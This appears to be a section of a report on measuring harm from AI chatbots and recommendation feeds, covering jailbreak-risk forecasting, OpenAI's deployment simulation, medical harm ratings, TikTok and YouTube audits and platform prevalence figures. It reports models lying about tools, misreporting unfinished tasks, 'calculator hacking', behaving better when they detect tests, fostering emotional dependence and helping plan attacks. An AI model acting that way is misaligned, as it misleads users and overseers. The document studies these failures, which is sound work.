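A line in these scores means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose a company tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% at least 0.01. Then −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of two-thirds. Applying the same factor twice more gives the forecast:

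| Share of queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 6.91 | 0.001 | measured |
| Top 0.1% | 4.61 | 0.01 | measured |
| Top 0.01% | 3.07 | 0.046 | forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 2.05 | 0.13 | forecast |

The worst query in the test got a harmful answer about one time in a hundred. But if the company expects 100,000 queries, it should expect the worst of them to get a harmful answer about one time in eight.

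The example uses two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short, but it shows how sensitive the forecast is to a single query. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top 0.1% is one query. If that query's elicitation probability had been 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for the top 0.001% would have been 0.044, a third as high.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for samples of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

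The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the 28% outside the tenfold range must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Many of these must have concerned tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was under two percentage points. Forecasting one in a billion when the true probability is one in a million is a thousandfold error, but it would not matter much at 90,000 queries.

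The forecasts were too low 34% of the time and too high more often than that. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time. An underestimate is the more dangerous mistake because it makes the worst query look safer than it is, which can persuade a company to release a model that it should have fixed.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. This takes little computation but ignores other wordings. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, they sampled full answers and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were more accurate there, typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and they correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query would succeed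 more than half the time.

A model can be risky even if no single query is, because small probabilities add up over many queries. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they started from 1,000 queries.

All of these forecasts rely on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the queries after release. The method corrects for having too few test queries, but not for having unrepresentative ones. Real queries can differ from the test queries because attackers try something different when their first attempts fail, and ordinary users find new uses for each new model. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out.

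Angell and colleagues combined the two methods, using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities and extreme value theory to make the forecast. They used 30% of their reworded requests to reliably predict the worst cases among the other 70%. This was an easy test of the assumption, since both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

### Replaying real conversations

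The most direct way to get realistic test questions is to reuse real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next answer. A grader model labels the answers, and the share that show a given behaviour is the forecast of how common it will be after release. For example, if 20 of 200,000 replayed answers contain hate speech, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real conversations so the company can check the forecast.

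The study covered 20 behaviours in four models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Eleven of the behaviours involved content that OpenAI prohibits or treats as sensitive, such as hate, help with violence, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concerned the model's honesty, such as whether it invented facts or claimed to have finished an unfinished task. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, and the researchers used these mainly to check their forecasts for that model.

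All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the study left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People may be more likely to use a temporary chat when they discuss something painful. If so, the forecasts would miss some of the conversations where a bad answer could do the most damage.

The forecasts were usually close, which is impressive for behaviours this rare. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 7. Forecasting was also difficult because rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next. This may be because OpenAI adjusts its models' instructions after release.

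#### Comparison with older tests

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test, which consists of past conversations in which a model misbehaved. The simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common with the next model 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

Those percentages cover only the 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got 12 of these right, and the older test, Challenging Prompts, got 7. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, which it had failed to elicit from any of the models, so it predicted no change. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%). Looking at large changes separately is reasonable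 because they matter most, but a company learns which changes were large only after release, so 74% is a better guide to how far it can trust a prediction beforehand.

A harder test compared the simulation with the simplest possible forecast, that every behaviour will be exactly as common in the new model as in the old one. Williams and colleagues preregistered this test for GPT-5.4, publishing their predictions and scoring method before looking at the results. The simulation failed the test. It scored better than the simple forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse overall, and chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable about 66% of the time.

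The main reason is that many behaviours were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, the model before it, and a forecast of no change is hard to beat when little changes. For the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation came closer to the truth in 8. For the other 9, it came closer in only 3. It therefore seems to detect real changes, but it also adds errors of its own where there is nothing to detect. A few behaviours show both:

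| Behaviour (per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The threefold underestimate for emotional reliance is concerning because a chatbot that encourages a lonely user to depend on it may well do more harm than one that asks for needless confirmation.

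Williams and colleagues preregistered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against. With the corrected figures, the simulation still estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts did (p = 0.047), but they do not count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

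#### The 21-fold miss

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 answers and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of three.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so the rates should have matched the real ones, but the largest gaps appeared here too. They conclude that most of the error came from technical differences between the replay system and the real product, and that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They say they have since fixed the main difference. Only forecasts for later models will show whether this removes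 the large errors.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replaying conversations can reveal problems nobody was looking for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search by Williams and colleagues found it in replayed conversations for that model, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is limited evidence that the search would catch other behaviours, because it is a single success with a fairly common one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would turn up at a rate above about 3 per 100,000, and none did.

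#### Tests that look like tests

Replayed conversations also resemble real use more closely than traditional tests do. This matters because models can often detect that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. Many traditional tests have obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

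Replaying is harder when a model can act as well as talk, for instance by editing files or sending messages. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the responses from files and websites, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When a third model was shown a real session and a simulated one, it misidentified which was real 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

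#### What replaying misses

OpenAI says that replaying conversations cannot reliably detect behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including an example. At a hundred million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about ten times daily. OpenAI therefore continues to use deliberately difficult tests and people who try to provoke bad answers.

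The conversations are also from the past, so each user was reacting to the old model's answers and might have written something else to the new one. The simulation replaces only a single answer, so it can't follow a conversation that would have gone differently. A much more capable model might also attract people with quite different requests. The four models in the study were fairly similar, so its results don't show how well the method would work after such a change.

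### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public collections. The best known is WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to older versions of ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish what they typed.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

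In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which covers more models, 95% of the predictions were within about a factor of eleven of the real rate. If the prediction is 10 per 100,000, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The predictions are accurate enough to tell a common behaviour from a rare one, but not to estimate how many people will encounter a given behaviour.

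The errors were much larger for behaviours related to tool use or long tasks, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't see the text in which a model reasons before it answers, because companies hide it. A grader who can read that reasoning may find that it contradicts what the model then states as fact. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the analysis without the reasoning text, the average error for the behaviours concerned rose only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold, although predictions of how often a model hides its uncertainty got considerably worse. An independent researcher can therefore make a rough forecast without the company's help. But Sheahan and Carroll needed OpenAI's private data to measure how rough the forecast is, and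 nobody has done the same check for another company's models.

### Doctors' ratings of medical answers

The graders in these studies decide whether an answer shows a certain behaviour, but not what would happen to someone who relied on it. In medicine, doctors can judge that. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had them do so for 100 cases based on questions that family doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford.

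For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might reasonably or unreasonably take, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug, for a total of 4,249 across all cases. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A 1 meant that doing it could cause severe harm, and a 9 meant that the doctor should do it and that leaving it out could cause severe harm. For a simple urinary infection, a standard antibiotic would get a high rating and an opioid a low one. A language model then checked which of the actions each AI system had recommended.

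The latest version of the study (2026) compares 20 language models and four medical tools that search the literature before answering. Depending on the system, the advice had the potential to cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The four medical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest an important medical test. An evaluation that checks only for dangerous statements would miss most of these omissions, because everything in the answer can be true and sensible.

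Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system did better. Whether this is reassuring depends on what the patient would otherwise have done. Doing nothing may be the realistic alternative for someone who can't get an appointment for months, but for most of the patients in these cases the alternative was a doctor's own judgement.

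The scoring made the rates too high in one respect, because the grading model often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without saying so. It also made them too low, since an error counted as severe only if all three doctors had rated it severe. The cases were difficult, as a family doctor had thought each one worth sending to a specialist, and the rates would probably be lower for everyday questions. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates of real clinical events.

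*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes another test of medical answers, cites a study in which doctors found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. It also cites a result in which different language models, acting as judges, were each consistent with themselves but barely agreed with one another. The agreement between their scores was 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

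In Wu and colleagues' study, by contrast, the grading model agreed with doctors at 0.80, slightly better than the doctors agreed with one another (0.78). The two figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different tasks and different measures of agreement. The grader also only had to check whether an answer recommended a particular action, because doctors had already decided how harmful it would be to do it or leave it out. Its result therefore doesn't show that a model could judge the harm by itself. Rates of "harmful" answers that rest entirely on a model's own judgement deserve more doubt unless someone has checked them against doctors' ratings.

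### From a bad answer to an injury

None of these tests measures whether people act on an answer and are hurt. Deployment Simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts in 127 of every 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 322, but neither figure measures how many users believed the false statements or were harmed as a result. Even the doctors in Wu and colleagues' study rated only what could happen if someone followed the advice completely.

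People often don't follow a language model's advice. Wu and colleagues ran an experiment in which 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for the same cases, some with access to GPT-5.4 and some without. Access improved the plans on average, but the doctors frequently left out the model's good suggestions, and their plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone. If doctors ignore much of the good advice, they may ignore some of the bad advice too. However, the experiment measured only the quality of the written plans, and no patient received treatment based on them.

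Suppose a chatbot leaves out an important test in 10% of cases, a doctor using it would order the test anyway nine times out of ten, and one patient in twenty has the disease the test would have found. The probability of harm is then 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.05%, which is 1/200 of the rate of bad answers. If patients ask the chatbot themselves and nobody else checks, the probability is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The chatbot gives the same answers in both cases, so the company can't learn which figure applies by testing the answers.

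As with a feed, harm can build up without any single output being bad. A lonely user might come to depend on a chatbot over hundreds of friendly answers, each of which a grader would find acceptable.

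## Outside audits with simulated users

Outsiders without company data can audit a recommender system by creating test accounts, sometimes called sockpuppets. They give each account an age, a country and a rule for what to watch, then record what the platform recommends. They need simulated users because a feed is generated for each person who opens the app, so it can't be tested with a fixed list of questions as a chatbot can. The recorded recommendations give an estimate of the exposure step of the harm chain for one kind of user.

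The method resembles an older test for discrimination, in which two people who differ only in, say, race apply for the same flat. To test whether age affects a feed, an auditor needs accounts that differ only in age. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) reanalyses an audit of this kind from spring 2023, with 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. Each profile represented an 8-year-old, a 16-year-old or a struggling 16-year-old. The profiles also varied by gender and race, making 12 combinations with an average of 33 profiles each. Auditors need several profiles per combination because two accounts with the same profile and viewing history still get somewhat different recommendations.

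### A TikTok audit, step by step

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) used 36 accounts, three for each combination of country (France, Italy or Sweden) and stated age (13, 16, 19 or 40). The accounts with a stated age of 40 were the adult controls. TikTok works out a user's country from their internet address, so the researchers routed each account's traffic through its assigned country. A script then scrolled through TikTok's website, pausing for half a second to a second between scrolls, and saved the details of every video that TikTok sent.

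Around New Year 2026, the accounts only scrolled, for five days per country. In April they scrolled, searched for words linked to seven kinds of harmful content, and scrolled again. The two rounds produced 36,971 different videos.

That is too many to label by hand. For each country, two native speakers labelled the same 100 videos as harmful or not harmful, then settled their disagreements together. They used 13 categories based on TikTok's own rules, including self-harm, hate speech, gambling and sexually suggestive content. Four AI models labelled the same 300 videos. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled a sample of about 6,000 videos, using the caption, a transcript and eight still frames from each. The whole job cost about $50.

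These are the shares of videos it labelled harmful when the accounts only scrolled:

| Stated age | France | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24.5% | 27.9% | 23.7% |
| 19 | 22.5% | 48.6% | 38.4% |

In the April sessions, sexually suggestive content was the largest category of harmful video for every country and age. A reader who sees "a quarter of videos were harmful" would therefore be wrong to assume that those videos were mainly about self-harm.

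The labels are also not very reliable. Gemini's agreement with the native speakers was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When Gemini was given the whole video instead of eight frames, the April rate for the French 16-year-old rose from 28.1% to 35.1%. Saffari and Pierri also corrected the April rates for the errors Gemini had made on the hand-labelled videos. At age 40, this raised the French rate to about 49%, above the Italian rate of about 38%, although the Italian rate had been the higher of the two before the correction. Gemini also refused to label 1.1% of videos, which tended to be the most explicit.

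The small number of accounts also makes the estimates less precise. The 48.6% for Italian 19-year-olds comes from roughly 150 videos, which would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points if the videos were independent. But they came from three accounts, and videos shown to the same account tend to be alike. If the correlation between them were 0.1, the correction Kaur uses for repetitive tests would reduce the 150 videos to the equivalent of about 25, and the margin would grow to about 20 points. The 26-point gap between Italy and France at age 19 may well be real, but the gaps at age 13 are too small to tell whether they are.

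### Audits that disagree

Auditors disagree on whether TikTok shows children less harmful content than it shows adults. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) collected over 7,000 videos, and their preliminary results showed minimal differences between youth and adult accounts. Saffari and Pierri cite another 2025 audit, by Eltaher and colleagues, in which accounts for 13-year-olds were shown harmful content significantly more often than accounts for 18-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. In Saffari and Pierri's own scrolling data, accounts for 13-year-olds in Italy and Sweden were shown harmful content much less often than accounts for 19-year-olds, but in France age made almost no difference.

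These results don't necessarily contradict one another, because the audits took place in different countries and months, compared different ages and used different labels. A platform can also change its filters between two audits without announcing it. Treating any one result as the answer for "teenagers on TikTok" would be a mistake.

The overall rates vary even more. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) reviews several earlier audits. In one, ten accounts set up to explore what boys and young men see got problematic content in 61.5% of recommendations on YouTube Shorts and 34.7% on TikTok. In another, within five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown to accounts that had expressed an interest in mental health were potentially harmful. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that TikTok showed simulated teenagers suicide-related content within 2.6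 minutes.

The first audit counted anti-feminist messages as problematic, but Saffari and Pierri's categories would include them only if they amounted to hate speech or harassment. The 2.6 minutes is the time until the first suicide-related video appeared, not the rate at which such videos appeared. If each video takes 15 seconds, the first one was among the first ten or so videos shown.

### How the script affects the result

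The auditor decides what the account does, and this can affect the share of harmful videos more than the account's age or country does. In Saffari and Pierri's April sessions, 9% to 44% of videos were harmful when the accounts scrolled, and 35% to 56% of results were harmful when the same accounts searched for harmful keywords. An auditor could truthfully report either the scrolling rate or the search rate as what TikTok shows a child. For one combination of country and age, the search rate was 7.5 times the scrolling rate.

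The feeds went back to normal after the searches, but the script had moved on from each video within about a second. TikTok responds to how much of a video people watch, so the script gave little sign that the account liked the results. A teenager who searched for the same words and watched the results might well find more of them in the feed the next day.

Platforms usually object that real people don't behave like test accounts, and the objection has some force. An account that watches every sad video to the end and skips everything else exaggerates how people behave, so its feed will be exaggerated too. Some academics share this concern. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues criticise audits that assume far more extreme viewing than any real user's.

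Auditors can reply that some of their accounts do almost nothing. Around New Year, Saffari and Pierri's simulated 13-year-olds only scrolled, and about a quarter of the videos they were shown were still labelled harmful. Auditors can also say that a filter meant to protect every child has failed if a child can get past it by typing a word into the search box, however few children do. The platform has the records that would show whether the test accounts are unusual.

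This is a good defence of the claim that a protection doesn't work, but a poor defence of a headline about what share of the videos shown to teenagers is harmful, because that share depends on how teenagers really behave.

### Counterfactual bots

Even a perfectly realistic account doesn't show how much of the exposure the recommender caused. Suppose a bot that follows YouTube's recommendations watches 20 far-right videos out of 60. If the person it imitates would have watched 30 out of 60 if left to choose their own videos, following the recommendations would have reduced that person's exposure.

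Hosseinmardi and colleagues built an experiment around this comparison. They started with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022 and picked 125 real viewing histories, of which 32 were centrist and 93 contained mostly far-right news. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the person's first 60 videos in the same order, so that the recommender had the same information about all four. Then they separated. One bot went on watching what the person had actually watched. The second always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. After another 60 videos, the researchers compared how partisan the bots' viewing had been:

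preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

On average the difference was positive for all three rules, so the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos, though they lingered on the homepage.

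Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect. This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender was moving people towards the far right in those years. But the bots copied the histories of real YouTube users, and YouTube had presumably recommended some of the videos those users "preferred". The experiment therefore compares people's actual choices with blindly following the recommender, and doesn't show what they would have watched without one.

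The finding may not carry over to other feeds either. On YouTube's website people choose from a list, so what they choose is clearly distinct from what the algorithm recommends. On TikTok the next video starts automatically, so a bot that watches whatever comes is much closer to an ordinary user. The study also gave every video from a channel the same partisan score, which makes sense for news but would be little use for finding a single dangerous dieting video on a fitness channel.

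### Simulated conversations with chatbots

*AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) points out that outsiders can collect public posts to see what a feed promotes, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Auditors therefore write the user's side of the conversation themselves.

In the simplest audits, each conversation is a single message. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026), Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that expressed symptoms of psychosis, such as suspicion or grandiose beliefs. They based these on an interview that clinicians use to assess people at risk of psychosis. They also wrote 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style as controls. In August 2025 they sent all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated each answer as completely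 appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

*ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) reports that, for the free version of ChatGPT, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic messages as for the ordinary ones. For GPT-5 Auto, the paid version at the time, they were nine times as high. Odds differ greatly from probabilities here. If 5% of answers to ordinary messages were less than fully appropriate, odds 43 times as high would mean about 69% for the psychotic messages, which is 14 times the probability. Nine times the odds would mean about 32%.

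GPT-5 did better than the free version, but their confidence intervals overlapped, according to JAMA Network's news release on the study. OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time the study came out, so the figures are for products that many people no longer use.

Single-message tests also can't show what happens when someone talks to a chatbot for weeks. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) tests five models with one long conversation in which a user becomes more and more delusional. According to 404 Media, the user's central belief was that reality is a computer simulation, and the researchers tested the models at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. Human raters judged GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini riskier than the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Every model got the same history, so the differences come from the models. But a model that would have challenged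 the user early on had no chance to redirect the conversation.

#### When a model plays the user

Auditors can have a second language model play the user so that the conversation can change course. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), this model has a goal for certain points in the conversation and adapts its wording to the chatbot's replies. Five experts rated how realistic the candidate models were without knowing which was which, and the team chose Claude Sonnet 5. The same simulated user talks to every chatbot, with the same goals.

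The Elevate benchmark (2026), from Digital Public Square and the Christchurch Call Foundation, uses simulated conversations to test whether chatbots encourage people who are drifting towards political violence. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the team based the opening messages on research into real extremists' online material. A panel that included people who help others leave violent movements then checked the messages for realism.

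The team tested 11 chatbots. In an interview in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), Rice describes two kinds of scenario. In the first, the user looks for information, and the chatbot should notice when to refuse or give only part of an answer. In the second, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more extreme. A refusal would be a strange response to someone angry about losing a job, so a benchmark that counted only refusals would miss much of what matters in the second kind.

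A chatbot fails a conversation when a majority of the judges say it did. Rice says the team didn't require unanimity because people disagree about where harm begins when someone is only venting. If three of five judges object to an answer, the answer fails under Elevate's rule but would pass if all five had to object. A chatbot's failure rate therefore depends partly on how the judges split when they disagree.

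For *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism, ran 180 tests of ten exchanges each on ten chatbots and companion apps. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes one of these tests, in which the companion app Nomi gradually gave way to a simulated user who blamed feminism for harming men, and ended by promising to stop defending feminism. This shows that a user could change the app's responses, but the test included no real users, so it doesn't show whether one would come away with stronger views.

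#### A user who never gives up

The instructions given to the simulated user can determine much of an audit's result. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to form a one-sided emotional attachment to them. If the chatbot expresses concern or suggests talking to real people, the model playing the user may acknowledge this but has to keep escalating. The simulated user must also rewrite any of its messages that an observer would read as backing off.

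Simulating users who persist whatever the chatbot says is a sensible way to test whether it holds firm under pressure. But the resulting failure rate applies only to people who would persist in the same way. Some lonely people would take the chatbot's suggestion to call a friend. If half of them did, the suggestion would prevent half of the worst conversations, and the test would not count this.

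The risk also depends on the chatbot. Researchers from the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots. Eight of the ten were willing to help plan a violent attack, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) also found wide gaps between four popular chatbots, and its results shifted after an update. Eight in ten is a share of products, not of conversations or people, so if most teenagers used the other two chatbots, few would be at risk from the eight.

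### From one kind of user to a population

An audit needs only one account to show that a certain kind of user could encounter something harmful. Finding nothing harmful is much weaker evidence that such users are safe. If none of 36 accounts gets a video encouraging suicide, up to about 8% of similar accounts could still get one, by the rule of three.

To estimate how many people are exposed, someone has to know how common each kind of user is:

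share of people exposed = Σ (share of users of each kind) × (share of that kind who are exposed)

Audits estimate how often a system responds harmfully to a simulated user, but not how often real users behave that way. Suppose a simulated user gets a chatbot to endorse violence in a third of conversations, and the chatbot has 100 million real conversations a day. If one in 10,000 of them resembles the script, the chatbot endorses violence about 3,300 times a day. If one in ten million does, it happens about three times. Repeating the audit with better judges might change the one-third to a quarter or a half, but that matters little when the share of real conversations resembling the script is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

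Hosseinmardi and colleagues could estimate the first factor because they had the browsing records. Far-right histories made up 93 of the 125 in their experiment, or 74%, but only 1.12% of all the histories they had sampled from the panel, so a simple average over the bots would have given far-right histories far too much weight. For chatbots, the closest thing outsiders have to such a panel is a group of volunteers who share their conversations, as in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study.

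## Records of systems in use

Companies that run feeds and chatbots record what people see and type, so they can estimate how common each kind of user is instead of guessing. They can use these records to estimate prevalence, which is the share of views, conversations or users in which something occurs. On a feed, prevalence measures the exposure step of the harm chain for real people.

### Views that break the rules

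A platform can't check everything it shows, so it checks a sample. Meta's *Prevalence*, the company's explanation of its method, describes how reviewers label a sample of views on Facebook and Instagram as breaking the rules or not. The estimate is:

prevalence = views of rule-breaking content / all views

Meta counts views because one post might be seen a million times and another never. It assumes that the impact of rule-breaking content is proportional to its views, so a view by a teenager with an eating disorder counts the same as a view by anyone else.

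Violations are rare, so a random sample of views contains few of them. If one view in 1,000 breaks the rules, reviewers who label 5,000 views will find only about five violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest learns more from each label. As in importance sampling, the company samples more heavily from posts that its safety software scores as risky, then reweights the results to correct for this.

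In a simplified version, suppose the software marks 5% of views as risky, and these include 80% of the violations. Reviewers label 2,500 risky views, of which 1.6% (about 40) are violations, and 2,500 other views, of which 0.02% (probably one or none) are. Weighting each group by its share of all views gives the right answer on average:

0.05 × 1.6% + 0.95 × 0.02% ≈ 0.1%

A single violation in the second group would add about 0.04 percentage points to the estimate. If the software is bad at spotting violations, more of them end up in that group, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. For three kinds of content, Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size chosen by views alone.

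Pinterest uses a language model as the grader and has people check some of the model's labels. This costs less than a tenth as much as human review, so the company can measure prevalence daily. Pinterest keeps the results for sensitive topics confidential.

YouTube and Meta publish theirs. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the share of YouTube views that went to rule-breaking videos fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has separate figures for different kinds of content:

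| Content | Share of views | Period |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, all violations except spam | 0.08–0.09% | October–December 2024 |
| Facebook, nudity and sexual activity | 0.07–0.08% | April–June 2026 |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.20–0.21% | April–June 2026 |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.14–0.15% | April–June 2026 |

Meta's ranges are 95% confidence intervals, but they cover only the uncertainty from sampling. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. If the retrained reviewers were right, the earlier estimate was about a third too low, and the true value was far outside its confidence interval.

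The measured prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026. Meta credits language models that helped it find such posts, but in March 2026 it had also announced that its next reports would use AI to measure prevalence. Some of the fall may therefore come from the change in how prevalence was measured.

A change in YouTube's rules can also change the rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on gambling slightly raised it in early 2025. Relaxing a rule would lower the rate even if people watched the same videos. When YouTube first published the rate in 2021, the NZ Herald pointed out that the figure relied on the company's own decisions about which videos broke the rules, with no independent audit.

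### Asking people about bad experiences

Companies also ask users directly. In the summer of 2021, Instagram ran a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* puts the number of users surveyed at almost 240,000. The results became public through lawsuits and Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant.

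Internal slides from Instagram (2024), which became a court exhibit, list 22 kinds of bad experience. Each survey respondent answered questions about five of them, chosen at random, and 51.6% said at least one had happened to them in the previous seven days.

This is a poor estimate of how many people Instagram harms in a week, because the 22 experiences include seeing too many ads, the app crashing, and feeling that too few people see one's posts, as well as unwanted sexual advances and seeing someone threaten self-harm. But the share would have been higher if everyone had answered all 22 questions.

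Answers to single questions are more useful. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) reports that 19% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic".

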